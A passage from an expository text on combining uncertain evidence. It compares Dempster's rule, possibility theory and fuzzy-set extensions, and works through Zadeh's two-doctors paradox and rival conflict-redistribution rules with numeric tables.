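| Normalised product | 0.1875 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.075 |

If both sources are reliable and used vague words, these numbers are possibilities, and the normalised product in the last row is the answer.

Now suppose that the same numbers are plausibilities, which come from crisp messages that may be wrong. The conversion formula turns the first row into masses of 0.2 on {2}, 0.3 on {2, 3}, 0.2 on {1, 2, 3} and 0.3 on Θ. The second row becomes 0.3 on {3}, 0.4 on {2, 3}, 0.1 on {1, 2, 3} and 0.2 on Θ. Dempster's rule intersects the sets and multiplies the masses:

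| | {3}: 0.3 | {2, 3}: 0.4 | {1, 2, 3}: 0.1 | Θ: 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {2}: 0.2 | contradiction: 0.06 | {2}: 0.08 | {2}: 0.02 | {2}: 0.04 |
| {2, 3}: 0.3 | {3}: 0.09 | {2, 3}: 0.12 | {2, 3}: 0.03 | {2, 3}: 0.06 |
| {1, 2, 3}: 0.2 | {3}: 0.06 | {2, 3}: 0.08 | {1, 2, 3}: 0.02 | {1, 2, 3}: 0.04 |
| Θ: 0.3 | {3}: 0.09 | {2, 3}: 0.12 | {1, 2, 3}: 0.03 | Θ: 0.06 |

Adding up the cells and dividing by 0.94 gives about 0.149 on {2}, 0.255 on {3}, 0.436 on {2, 3}, 0.096 on {1, 2, 3} and 0.064 on Θ. Neither {2} nor {3} contains the other, so the result is not consonant and no possibility distribution can represent it.

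The four answers now have plausibilities of about 0.160, 0.745, 0.851 and 0.064. The possibilities in the first table are all 1.175 times as large. Both methods start from the same products, 0.15, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.06. Possibility theory divides them by 0.8, the highest product, and Dempster's rule divides them by 0.94, the mass left after removing the contradiction.

The two results rank the answers identically but support them differently. Dempster's rule gives answer 2 a belief of 0.149, while possibility theory gives it a necessity of 0. On the crisp reading, the first source might have meant exactly {2}, which adds support for answer 2. On the vague reading, each source's statement has a single meaning, which fits answer 3 best. The difference would hardly matter for betting, since the pignistic probability of answer 3 is about 0.52 either way.

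### Mass on fuzzy sets

Denœux combines the two theories by letting a mass function assign mass to fuzzy sets. As in Dempster's construction, a piece of evidence has several interpretations, each with a probability, but an interpretation can now imply a vague statement. He calls the result an epistemic random fuzzy set, "epistemic" because the probabilities describe what someone knows about the evidence rather than a random process that produces fuzzy data. The plausibility of a proposition is its average possibility over the interpretations, and its belief is its average necessity.

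Suppose the mechanic phoned in his report, and there is a 0.3 chance that he was talking about another pump. The fuzzy set "low-pitched" gets a mass of 0.7, and the whole frame gets 0.3. The belief in a failed bearing is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

The engineer can now merge this report with the sensor's. For each pair of interpretations, the engineer multiplies the membership degrees and calls the highest product h. Dividing the products by h gives the conclusion, whose weight is the product of the two masses times h. If the sensor were infallible and the mechanic fully trusted, their reports would agree only to degree 0.4, because that is the highest membership degree of either the valve or the seal in "low-pitched".

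| | Sensor works (0.8): {V, S} | Sensor faulty (0.2): Θ |
|---|---|---|
| This pump (0.7): "low-pitched" | seal 1, valve 0.25: 0.56 × 0.4 = 0.224 | "low-pitched": 0.14 |
| Another pump (0.3): Θ | {V, S}: 0.24 | Θ: 0.06 |

The weights add up to 0.664, so the degree of conflict is 0.336. After rescaling, the seal has a belief of 0.25 and a plausibility of 0.87. The bearing has a belief of 0.13 and a plausibility of 0.30, and the valve has 0 and 0.56. The engineer should suspect the seal, which neither report favoured on its own.

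Both older theories are special cases. If all the sets are crisp, h is either 1 or 0, and the calculation is Dempster's rule. If each source puts all its mass on one fuzzy set, the calculation is the normalised product of those sets. Combining any random fuzzy set with ordinary probabilities gives ordinary probabilities, as in Bayes's theorem.

The pump example also shows that the new theory is sometimes unnecessary. Converting the mechanic's report into nested crisp masses and applying Dempster's rule gives the same beliefs, because the sensor's sets are crisp. The two treatments differ only when one vague set is combined with another, for instance if the second mechanic's "slow leak" is added.

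### Yen's earlier extension

John Yen had already assigned mass to fuzzy sets in *Generalizing the Dempster-Shafer Theory to Fuzzy Sets* (1990). He wanted to handle rules such as "if the person is bald, his age is not young" when baldness is only probable. He complained that earlier generalizations, including Zadeh's, no longer treated belief and plausibility as lower and upper bounds on a probability.

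Yen therefore defined belief as the solution to an optimisation problem. The mass on a set can be assigned to any of its members, and the belief in a proposition is the smallest total that could be assigned to it. To apply this to a fuzzy set, he used the conversion formula to cut the set into nested crisp sets, then divided its mass among them. A mass of 0.7 on "low-pitched" becomes 0.42 on {B}, 0.21 on {S, B} and 0.07 on the frame.

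Yen intersected fuzzy sets by taking the minimum of their membership degrees. If the highest degree in an intersection was below 1, he scaled the degrees up, scaled the mass down by the same factor and counted the lost mass as conflict. Because this scaling changes the sets, the result could depend on the order of the reports, so he postponed it until all of them were in. Denœux multiplies the degrees instead, which makes the result independent of the order.

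They also disagree about how belief in a vague proposition should respond to small changes in the evidence. Yen altered the membership degrees of one fuzzy set in three ways. With Ronald Yager's 1982 formula, the share of the set's mass that counted towards the belief stayed at 0.5 each time. With Yen's own formula, it moved from 0.6 to 0.625, 0.5 and 0.675, which he considered an advantage. Denœux points out that membership degrees are hard to determine precisely, so insensitivity could equally be a virtue. In his example, someone has drawn 28 black balls in 100 draws and asks whether most of the next four will be black. Zadeh's formula gives a belief of 0.143 and a plausibility of 0.253, and Yen's gives 0.128 and 0.236. Denœux leaves the choice between the formulas open.

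The larger difference is over what belief means. If belief is a lower bound on a probability, as Yen wanted, Halpern and Fagin's objection applies, because Dempster's rule should not be used to combine such bounds. Denœux (2022), in *Reasoning with fuzzy and uncertain evidence using epistemic random fuzzy sets*, rejects that interpretation of belief and does not assume that a true probability exists.

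### Coin tosses as fuzzy evidence

Random fuzzy sets also answer one of the probabilists' objections. Under Shafer's 1976 proposal, a head gave coin machine A a plausibility of 1 and machine B a plausibility of 0.25, and a tail gave the reverse. Dempster's rule turned one head and one tail into support for each machine, although together they favour neither. The error grows with more tosses. After ten heads and ten tails, the rule puts almost exactly one half on each machine and almost nothing on the frame, as if the odds were known to be even.

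If each toss instead yields a single fuzzy set of likely machines, the engineer multiplies 1 by 0.25 for A and 0.25 by 1 for B. Normalising gives both machines a possibility of 1, which is the right answer whether there are two tosses or twenty.

Denœux derives this treatment from two requirements. Combining the evidence with prior probabilities must give the same result as Bayes's theorem, and combining two independent observations must give the same result as treating them as a single joint observation. Many belief functions meet the first requirement, so he selects among them by the least commitment principle, which Cuzzolin states as choosing the least informative belief function that satisfies the constraints. This leads back to Shafer's proposal, which Shafer gave up because it fails the second requirement. Under some further conditions, the only crisp mass functions that meet both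 requirements are ordinary probabilities, and Halpern and Fagin used this to question whether belief functions were useful for statistics. A fuzzy set with a mass of 1, however, meets both requirements.

The drawback is that "fuzzy" now covers a coin toss, which involves no vague words. Denœux admits that this is surprising. He describes the result as a fuzzy set of likely values, but a sceptic could say that he chose the label because it lets him use the rule that works. The degrees do have a meaning in terms of frequencies. In a test with 100 draws from an urn in which 30% of the balls were black, the proportions with a degree above about 0.15 included the true one 95.25% of the time, against a target of 95%. This supports the method for statistical data but doesn't test how well the rule handles testimony.

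The 2022 paper extends the theory to continuous quantities. Its main tool is the Gaussian random fuzzy number, a bell-shaped fuzzy set whose centre is uncertain and follows a normal distribution. The three parameters are the mean and variance of the centre, and a precision that determines how narrow the fuzzy set is. With infinite precision it is an ordinary normal distribution, with zero variance it is a possibility distribution, and with zero precision it represents total ignorance.

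Suppose measurements scatter around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 1, and 25 of them average 10. The prediction for the next measurement has a mean of 10, a variance of 1 and a precision of 25, and its expected value lies between 9.75 and 10.25. After 100 measurements with the same average, the range narrows to between 9.87 and 10.13, while the variance remains 1. The prediction therefore separates chance, represented by the variance, from ignorance, represented by the range. A single probability for an untested coin does not separate them. Combining two predictions of this form gives a third of the same form, so a computer needs to store only the mean, variance and precision for each source.

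### Which kind of evidence?

A user has to know what evidence a set of beliefs came from, because it can't be worked out from the numbers alone. Denœux proves that infinitely many fuzzy mass functions can produce the same consonant belief function, and these mass functions combine differently. An engineer who takes a list of beliefs from a database without a record of the evidence therefore cannot tell which combination rule to apply.

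When users have the evidence, Denœux suggests treating natural language and statistical data as fuzzy, and using Dempster's rule for nested sets that arise from several sensor readings or expert opinions, each with its own confidence. Yen instead distinguishes the two cases by the number of items of evidence, with a single item giving one fuzzy set and several giving nested crisp sets.

Their tests seem to give different results for the expert who estimated the lifetime of a bearing with three nested intervals. The intervals are crisp and the expert is unsure of them, which suggests Dempster's rule. But the intervals express a single judgement, which suggests a fuzzy set, and Dubois and Prade turned them into possibilities.

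The opinion-poll account of membership degrees is a harder problem for the distinction between fuzzy evidence and uncertain crisp evidence. On that account, a word such as "young" stands for one of several crisp intervals, each with a probability. That makes it uncertain crisp evidence, and Dempster's rule would be the right way to combine statements from two speakers who set their limits independently. The distinction holds only if membership degrees are something other than the probabilities of crisp meanings, and fuzzy logicians disagree about whether they are.

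In *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2026) avoid the question by translating every mass function into degrees between 0 and 1, one for each subset of the frame. They combine these degrees with any t-norm (fuzzy "and") or t-conorm (fuzzy "or"). The translation is reversible, and the combined degrees always translate back into a valid mass function.

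In one of their examples, one source gives three answers the probabilities 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, and a second source gives them 0.10, 0.65 and 0.25. To find an answer's degree, the method compares its probability with that of every answer, including itself, and adds up the smaller value from each comparison. The degrees are 1, 0.75 and 0.45 for the first source and 0.3, 1 and 0.6 for the second. Taking the minimum for each answer leaves 0.3, 0.75 and 0.45. The largest of these is 0.25 short of 1, so the method records a conflict of 0.25. Converting the degrees back into probabilities and rescaling them gives about 0.13, 0.63 and 0.23.

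Bayes's theorem would give 0.19, 0.68 and 0.13. Zhou and colleagues stress that both methods favour the second answer, but they rank the other two in opposite orders. For independent sources, this difference is a reason to prefer Bayes. The minimum is meant for sources that overlap, where the product in Denœux's rule would count shared evidence twice. The user still has to choose one operation for the single answers and another for the larger sets. The degrees of the single answers also come from pignistic probabilities, which Smets wanted to keep out of the combining stage.

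Aambø (2026) attempts a more abstract unification in *A categorical formalization of epistemic uncertainty frameworks*, which defines a general system of ordered values with an operation for fusing them. Possibility theory, interval probabilities and the certainty factors of early expert systems all fit the definition, but he does not yet see how to include Dempster-Shafer theory. He proves that if the values form a single scale with total ignorance at the top, the minimum is the only fusion operation that leaves a repeated report unchanged. On such a scale, no operation can both leave repeated reports unchanged and let independent sources reinforce each other, as the product does.

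Combining random fuzzy sets also requires normalising, which is unstable when two reports barely overlap. In that case, Denœux suggests taking the union of the reports, which requires no normalising.

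## Zadeh's two doctors and the discarding of conflict

The most famous pair of reports that barely overlap comes from Zadeh, who used it against Dempster's rule in a 1979 memorandum and again in 1984, when he reviewed Shafer's book. Two doctors examine a patient who has exactly one of three diseases: meningitis (M), concussion (C) or a brain tumour (T). The first doctor puts a mass of 0.99 on meningitis and 0.01 on a tumour. The second puts 0.99 on concussion and 0.01 on a tumour. Dempster's rule combines them as follows:

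| | {C}: 0.99 | {T}: 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| {M}: 0.99 | contradiction: 0.9801 | contradiction: 0.0099 |
| {T}: 0.01 | contradiction: 0.0099 | {T}: 0.0001 |

The contradictory cells sum to 0.9999, which is the degree of conflict, κ. Dividing the one remaining cell, 0.0001, by 1 − κ, also 0.0001, gives the tumour a mass of 1. The rule therefore makes the tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

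The tumour's combined mass would still be 1 if each doctor had given it 0.1, or one in a million. If either had given it exactly 0, κ would be 1 and the rule would have no result.

Zadeh blamed normalisation. The table shows that, before this step, almost all the product mass is contradictory and only 0.0001 supports a tumour, which fairly represents two doctors who disagree. Normalisation discards the contradictory mass and raises the support for a tumour to 1, so a surgeon who sees only the final figure cannot tell this case from one in which both doctors found a tumour.

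### Evidence that cannot be combined

Zadeh later claimed that some evidence should not be combined at all. Zadeh (1986), in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, treated a mass function as the summary of a database table. In his example, a company knows the ages of its five employees only as ranges: 22–26, 20–22, 30–35, 20–22 and 28–30. Two employees are certainly between 20 and 25 and one more may be, so the belief for that range is 2/5 and the plausibility is 3/5.

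A second source adds a second column of ranges for the same people. If the two entries in a row do not overlap, at least one of them must be wrong. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, first presented in 1986, Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) argued that two mass functions can be combined only if both could summarize a single table with no such rows.

No such table exists if a set in one mass function shares no answer with any set in the other. This is true of the two doctors, because nothing in the second doctor's report is compatible with meningitis. There may also be no table even when every set shares an answer with some set in the other mass function. Suppose one source puts 2/3 on a set and 1/3 on a second set disjoint from it, while another source puts 1/3 on the first set and 2/3 on the second. In a table of three people, the first set appears twice in one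 column and once in the other, so at least one row pairs the two disjoint sets.

Under this requirement, two probability distributions over single answers could be combined only if they were identical, since every row would need the same answer in both columns. The conflicting pump sensors could not be combined either. "Valve or seal" would fill eight of the ten rows in one column and "bearing" would fill five in the other, so at least three rows would clash.

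Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a reply first presented in 1987, objected that the two summaries need not describe the same people. For Yen, each mass function covers only the cases in which its evidence is present. One might describe the ages of a company's accountants and another the ages of its employees in California. Their combination then describes the accountants in California, the only people who need entries in both columns. Yen proved that a table without clashes exists whenever at least one set from the first source overlaps one from the second, which is exactly when Dempster's rule gives a result.

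The table in Yen's proof shows why the combined diagnosis is a tumour. It has 100 patients with the first doctor's findings, of whom 99 have meningitis and one has a tumour, and 100 with the second doctor's findings, of whom 99 have concussion and one has a tumour. The patient in Zadeh's example has both doctors' findings, and the only patient in the table with both has a tumour.

Yen conceded that many tables are usually possible and that choosing one requires further assumptions, such as conditional independence. The doctors' case requires no such choice, because a tumour is the only disease that occurs in both groups.

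Yen also translated Zadeh's claim into probabilities. If each mass function sets bounds on the same unconditional probabilities, the first doctor's function requires the probability of meningitis to be 0.99 and the second's requires it to be 0. No distribution can satisfy both, so on that interpretation Zadeh was right to refuse the combination. The two men were using masses in the two ways that Halpern and Fagin later distinguished.

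### Bayes and possibility theory on the same patient

Bayes's theorem can also produce this result, so the problem is not unique to belief functions. Suppose both doctors started from equal probabilities for the three diseases, and that their findings are independent given the disease. The probability of each disease given both sets of findings is then proportional to the product of the probabilities the two doctors gave it. The products are 0.99 × 0 for meningitis, 0 × 0.99 for concussion and 0.01 × 0.01 for a tumour, so the tumour again gets a probability of 1.

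Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, derive the version of this calculation for yes/no questions. It is correct if both reports are calibrated, start from the same prior probability and rest on conditionally independent evidence. In their simulations of cases that meet these conditions, the true probability was 0.94 when both reports were 0.8, whereas averaging gives 0.8.

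The result of combining the doctors' opinions depends on how finely the question divides the answers. If the only question is whether the patient has a tumour, both doctors assign 0.01 to yes and 0.99 to no. Dempster's rule then gives the tumour 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9801), or about 0.0001, instead of 1. The doctors agree that there is almost certainly no tumour, but for incompatible reasons, which a frame of two answers cannot represent. Shafer's requirement that the frame separate everything the evidence bears on favours the longer list of diseases. A Bayesian would add that the findings are not independent given "no tumour", since findings typical of meningitis make findings typical of concussion less likely.

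Possibility theory has the same problem if its users assume that both doctors are reliable. Each doctor's favourite gets a possibility of 1, the tumour about 0.01 and the remaining disease 0:

| | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Second doctor | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Normalised minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
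| Adaptive rule | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |

Normalising the minimum makes the tumour certain, as Dempster's rule does. Because the two reports overlap by only 0.01, Dubois and Prade's adaptive rule leaves meningitis and concussion each with a possibility of 0.99. The tumour still ranks first, but its necessity is only 0.01, so the combined reports give almost no certainty about the diagnosis.

Bychkova, Bychkov and Lytvynchuk (2025), in *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox*, present possibility theory as the solution. They say they combine the doctors' opinions by taking the minimum, and they report possibilities of 1 for meningitis, 1 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour. But the minimum gives 0 for the first two diseases, and their figures are those of the maximum, which assumes only that at least one doctor is right. That assumption removes the paradox, and a user of belief functions could also make it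 by taking unions of sets. Their practical advice is better than their calculation. They recommend that an AI system show κ to its user as a warning of bad data or disagreement between experts, and that a senior physician then look for the cause.

### What the zeros do

The first doctor's 0 for concussion and the second doctor's 0 for meningitis produce the paradox. Suppose each doctor allows the other's diagnosis a small probability and takes it from the favourite. Dempster's rule and Bayes's theorem with equal priors then agree on the tumour:

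| Probability given to the other doctor's diagnosis | Combined result for the tumour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.83 |
| 0.0001 | 0.34 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 |

If each zero is replaced with 0.01, meningitis and concussion get just under 0.5 each and the tumour gets 0.005, half of what either doctor gave it. That is roughly what most people would expect. But no doctor can judge whether a disease has a probability of one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, and the tumour gets 0.05 if the zeros are replaced with the first figure and 0.83 if they are replaced with the second. When κ is this close to 1, the result depends on differences in probability that are too small for the experts to judge.

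A zero is also a much stronger statement than a doctor is likely to intend. A doctor can assign it because a test has excluded the disease or because the doctor did not think of it. The rule treats both as an exclusion that no later evidence can undo. Bayes's theorem does the same with a prior probability of 0, which is why Lindley advised against assigning 0 or 1 to anything that logic doesn't settle.

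Dempster's rule can disagree with Bayes's theorem even after the zeros are removed. Suppose tumours are rare, with a prior probability of 0.01, and the other two diseases have 0.495 each. Each doctor takes this into account and reports 0.98 for the favoured disease and 0.01 for each of the others. Neither set of findings has changed the tumour's probability, but each makes one of the other two diseases much less likely, so Bayes's theorem raises the tumour's probability to 0.20. Dempster's rule gives 0.005, because both reports already include the rarity of tumours and the rule counts it twice. Tammet and colleagues describe the same error for multiplied odds. The remedy is to ask each doctor only what the findings add and to enter the prior probabilities once, as a separate mass function.

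### Doubting the doctors

In *Shedding New Light on Zadeh's Criticism of Dempster's Rule of Combination* (2005), Rolf Haenni replied that the fault lay in Zadeh's model of the situation, not in the rule. Zadeh assigned his numbers as if both doctors were fully reliable. People who find the result absurd do not believe this, because two such diagnoses would naturally make them suspect that one doctor is mistaken. In *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (2005), Haenni and Hartmann developed a general model for independent, partially reliable sources within Dempster-Shafer theory.

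Discounting, which moves part of each doctor's mass to the whole frame, is the simplest way to put the suspicion into the numbers. If we trust each doctor to degree 0.9, the first doctor's masses become 0.891 on meningitis, 0.009 on a tumour and 0.1 on the frame, and the second doctor's change in the same way. The products that survive are:

M: 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891

C: 0.1 × 0.891 = 0.0891

T: 0.009 × 0.009 + 2 × 0.009 × 0.1 = 0.0019

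Θ: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

They add up to 0.19, so κ is 0.81. Rescaling gives 0.47 for meningitis, 0.47 for concussion, 0.01 for the tumour and 0.05 left open. As with the pump sensors, the conflict also lowers each doctor's probability of being reliable, here from 0.9 to 0.47. The probability that both are reliable falls to 0.0004.

Other degrees of trust give the following results:

| Trust in each doctor | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Left open |
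|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9999 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

Tumour is the leading diagnosis only if each doctor's report is worthless in fewer than about one in 10,000 cases. No doctor is that reliable, so Zadeh's result follows from an assumption that nobody would make about real people.

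Zadeh's followers were not satisfied. *DSmT*, which presents a rival approach called Dezert-Smarandache theory, objects that Haenni solves a modified example and leaves the original problem open. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* criticises discounting as an ad hoc way to repair a result after it has gone wrong. That objection holds if an analyst picks the discount rate only after disliking the result, because the analyst is then choosing the answer. But an analyst can set the rate beforehand from the doctors' records, and the table shows that the exact rate hardly affects the result for the tumour. In the original problem, if the doctors are infallible about what they exclude, the patient has a tumour.

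Daniel, in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, accepts that conclusion for reliable and independent doctors and adds a possibility between the two positions. The doctors may be entirely reliable in medicine but give numbers that don't match what they think, because they, or the engineer who interviewed them, misunderstood what a mass is. Perhaps the doctor who favours concussion should have put 0.89 on it, 0.01 on a tumour and 0.10 on the frame. The other might have meant 0.80 for meningitis, 0.01 for a tumour, 0.05 for "meningitis or tumour" and 0.14 for the frame. Dempster's rule then gives concussion 0.55, meningitis 0.35 and the tumour 0.013, with the rest on larger sets. Few people would find this result strange, even though the conflict is still 0.77.

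Daniel therefore warns against judging a case by the size of κ alone. Users also need to know why the sources conflict. Low conflict does not guarantee a sound result either, because the sources may share evidence.

Another approach keeps the contradiction. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (Bílková, Frittella and colleagues, 2022) builds belief functions on a logic in which a computer may have been told that a statement is true, that it is false, both, or neither. "Told both" is an ordinary state of information, like a database that lists two birthdays for the same person, so contradictory evidence can keep its mass without rescaling. The logic records that the doctors contradict each other about meningitis, but a surgeon would still have to decide which of them to believe.

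### A second opinion that changes nothing

Dezert, Wang and Tchamova, in *On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory*, published in 2012, maintained that high conflict was not the real trouble. They offered an example that Tchamova and Dezert, in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, work out in full and suggest reading as two doctors' diagnoses. Suppose the first doctor now puts 0.6 on meningitis and 0.4 on "meningitis or concussion". The second puts 0.1 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.8 on a tumour and 0.1 on the whole frame:

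| | {M, C}: 0.1 | {T}: 0.8 | Θ: 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {M}: 0.6 | {M}: 0.06 | contradiction: 0.48 | {M}: 0.06 |
| {M, C}: 0.4 | {M, C}: 0.04 | contradiction: 0.32 | {M, C}: 0.04 |

The surviving masses are 0.12 on meningitis and 0.08 on "meningitis or concussion". Dividing them by 0.2 gives 0.6 and 0.4, which is the first doctor's report unchanged. The second doctor's report has no effect on the result, even though that doctor was fairly confident of a tumour.

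The same happens with any numbers of this form. Call the first doctor's masses a and 1 − a, and let the second doctor put b₁ on "meningitis or concussion", b₂ on the frame and the remainder on a tumour. Combination multiplies each of the first doctor's masses by b₁ + b₂, and normalisation divides by b₁ + b₂, so the result is again a and 1 − a. Tchamova and Dezert call this the "dictatorial power" of the first source. The conflict is 1 − b₁ − b₂, which can be close to 0 or close to 1, so the unsuitability of Dempster's rule for highly conflicting sources cannot explain the example.

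They consider, and then reject, the natural reply that the second doctor's report should change nothing. The first doctor gives a tumour a plausibility of 0, which leaves meningitis and concussion. The second doctor doesn't favour either, because "meningitis or concussion" and the whole frame both cover the two diseases equally. On this argument, the second report adds no information once the tumour is excluded.

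Tchamova and Dezert consider this reasoning fallacious because it treats the first doctor's partial knowledge as absolute truth and adjusts only the second doctor's report to fit. They argue that the opinions of equally reliable sources should count equally. But equally reliable witnesses can have unequal effects. If one witness is certain that the burglar was not a woman and another thinks the burglar probably was, accepting the first statement as reliable rules out a woman, whatever odds the second witness gives. If the first doctor excluded a tumour from partial knowledge, that doctor should not have given a tumour a plausibility of 0.

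Discounting the first doctor to 0.9 again changes the result to 0.39 for meningitis, 0.29 for "meningitis or concussion", 0.29 for a tumour and 0.04 for the frame. The second doctor's confidence now matters as well. If the second doctor had put only 0.1 on a tumour, 0.5 on "meningitis or concussion" and 0.4 on the frame, the tumour would have received 0.01.

Tchamova and Dezert derive from the example what they call a theorem, that Dempster-Shafer theory rests on a logical contradiction. They argue that if one source excludes the tumour with certainty and another excludes everything but the tumour, each must possess the absolute truth, yet the rule gives no result. This shows only that two sources that contradict each other completely cannot both be infallible. The rule assumes that a non-contradictory interpretation exists, and when κ is 1 that assumption is false. Bayes's theorem also gives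 no result after an observation that had been assigned a probability of 0.

Part of their complaint still holds despite the reply. In the example, the combined masses are identical whether the second doctor contradicted the first with a mass of 0.01 or 0.99. Someone who sees only those masses learns nothing about the disagreement. This was Zadeh's original objection to normalisation.

### The Z-box

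In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, a 2015 conference paper, Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to settle the matter by experiment. They used a version of Zadeh's example with masses of 0.9 and 0.1, and designed a circuit with a lamp for each of the three diseases and a branch for each doctor. With only the first branch on, about 32.5 milliamperes flow through lamp A, none through lamp B and 3.6 through lamp C, or shares of 0.9, 0 and 0.1. The second branch does the same with lamps A and B exchanged. With both branches on, the currents are 32.5, 32.5 and 6.9 milliamperes, or shares of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, whereas Dempster's rule would have given lamp C the entire share.

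Dezert and colleagues conclude that nature does not combine sources by Dempster's rule. The combined currents come from a circuit simulator, but there is no reason to doubt them. When two branches feed the same lamp, their currents add. If the branches carry equal total currents, each lamp's share of the combined current is therefore the average of its shares in the two branches. The circuit would give this result no matter which way of weighing two medical opinions is right.

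The masses in the circuit do not measure uncertainty. Dezert and colleagues ask which lamp shines most brightly. With the first branch on, lamp A certainly does, so its share of 0.9 is not a degree of belief. With both branches on, lamps A and B tie, so the question no longer has the single right answer that the frame requires. Closing the second switch also changes the circuit, whereas a second doctor examines the same patient.

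Averaging fits here because it meets the conditions that Tammet and colleagues give. They consider an average correct if exactly one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. Their example is a query about "Cambridge", which may mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. Similarly, a randomly chosen bit of the current is equally likely to have come from the first branch or the second, so its chance of having passed through lamp A is half of 0.9. Zadeh's patient would fit this pattern if one of the doctors had examined the wrong person and nobody knew which one. Meningitis and concussion would then each have a probability of 0.495, and the tumour 0.01.

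Dezert and colleagues say that the choice of interpretation is not their concern, and they think that looking for a physical experiment to confirm Dempster's rule in general is futile. Such an experiment is easy to imagine, at least for Zadeh's numbers. Equal amounts of red, green and blue light shine through two filters in a row. The first passes 90% of the red, none of the green and 10% of the blue. The second passes none of the red, 90% of the green and 10% of the blue. The fractions multiply, so only blue light gets through both filters, and only 1% of it.

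## Rival rules for combining conflicting sources

Critics and defenders of Dempster's rule agree on the table of products for Zadeh's two doctors, one nearly sure of meningitis and the other of concussion. They disagree about the contradictory cells, which hold 0.9999 of the mass. Many rival rules keep the table and send this mass somewhere else. Most of them fit one formula, which Smarandache and Dezert, in *The SDL Combination Rule of Evidence*, credit to Inagaki and, ten years later, to Lefevre, Colot and Vannoorenberghe:

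m(A) = m∩(A) + s(A) × κ

m∩(A) = sum of m₁(F) × m₂(G) over all pairs with F ∩ G = A

The shares s(A) sum to 1, and each is the fraction of the conflict assigned to the set A. Dempster's rule assigns the conflict in proportion to m∩(A), so the tumour, the only answer with nonzero m∩, receives all of it. Since the shares can take any values that sum to 1, the formula allows infinitely many rules, and anyone who proposes one needs a reason to prefer it.

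### Where the conflicting mass goes

Smets leaves the conflict on the empty set, so s(∅) = 1. The doctors' reports then combine to 0.9999 on the empty set and 0.0001 on the tumour. Smets reads the mass on the empty set as support for "none of the listed answers", an open-world reading in which the frame may be incomplete. This suits the two disagreeing pump sensors, because the motor was never on the list and the 0.4 of conflict could be a sign that it has failed. El-Mahassni (2019), in *A Protocol for Selecting a Rule of Combination*, advises analysts of cyber sensors to choose a rule partly by whether they believe their list of outcomes is complete.

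But conflict can also come from a bad sensor or a mistaken doctor, and the mass on the empty set doesn't distinguish these causes. Smets's rule also doesn't remove Zadeh's paradox. When the surgeon has to act, Smets's method uses pignistic probabilities, which require normalising first, and this again gives the tumour a probability of 1. Smets's rule does let the surgeon see the 0.9999 conflict before deciding whether to normalise.

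Yager assigns all the conflict to the whole frame, so s(Θ) = 1. He reasons that conflict makes the result unreliable, so the conflicting mass should count as ignorance. Combining the doctors' reports this way gives 0.9999 to the frame and 0.0001 to the tumour. The rule is very cautious, and it discards the doctors' agreement that a tumour is unlikely. If the surgeon converts the result into pignistic probabilities, each disease gets about a third, with the tumour ahead by 0.0001.

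Dubois and Prade look at each contradictory cell separately. If two sets overlap, they assume that both sources are right and take the intersection. If the sets clash, they assume that one source is right and take the union:

m(A) = m∩(A) + sum of m₁(F) × m₂(G) over all pairs with F ∩ G = ∅ and F ∪ G = A

For the doctors this gives 0.9801 to "meningitis or concussion", 0.0099 to "meningitis or tumour", 0.0099 to "concussion or tumour" and 0.0001 to the tumour. The surgeon learns that the patient almost certainly has meningitis or concussion, but can't tell which from the reports.

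The disjunctive rule takes the union in every cell, whether or not the sets clash:

m(A) = sum of m₁(F) × m₂(G) over all pairs with F ∪ G = A

The disjunctive rule assumes only that at least one source is right. It gives the same result as Dubois and Prade's rule for the doctors, because both doctors put mass only on single diseases. The results differ for the pump sensors. The first sensor put 0.8 on "valve or seal", the second put 0.5 on "bearing", and each left the remainder on the frame. Dubois and Prade's rule gives 0.4 to "valve or seal", 0.1 to the bearing and 0.5 to the frame. The disjunctive rule puts everything on the frame, because every union in the table covers all three parts.

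The doctors' diagnoses conflict only if we assume that the patient has exactly one disease. Dezert and Smarandache drop that assumption in *DSmT* and allow mass on "both meningitis and concussion", which would receive 0.9801. That makes sense for a patient who can have two diseases at once, but the number of propositions grows quickly. Three possible answers give 19 propositions instead of 8 subsets, and four give 167 instead of 16. If the diseases exclude each other, DSmT's "hybrid" rule gives the same numbers for the doctors as Dubois and Prade's.

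The same two researchers also developed proportional conflict redistribution. Its best-known version, PCR5, returns the mass of each contradictory cell to the two sets that produced it, in proportion to the masses they brought:

m(A) = m∩(A) + sum over all F with F ∩ A = ∅ of [ m₁(A)² m₂(F) / (m₁(A) + m₂(F)) + m₂(A)² m₁(F) / (m₂(A) + m₁(F)) ]

The cell for meningitis and concussion has a mass of 0.9801, which is split evenly between them. The cell for meningitis and the tumour has a mass of 0.0099, which is split 99 to 1 in favour of meningitis. The cell for concussion and the tumour has the same mass, split 99 to 1 in favour of concussion. Meningitis and concussion end up with about 0.49985 each and the tumour with about 0.0003.

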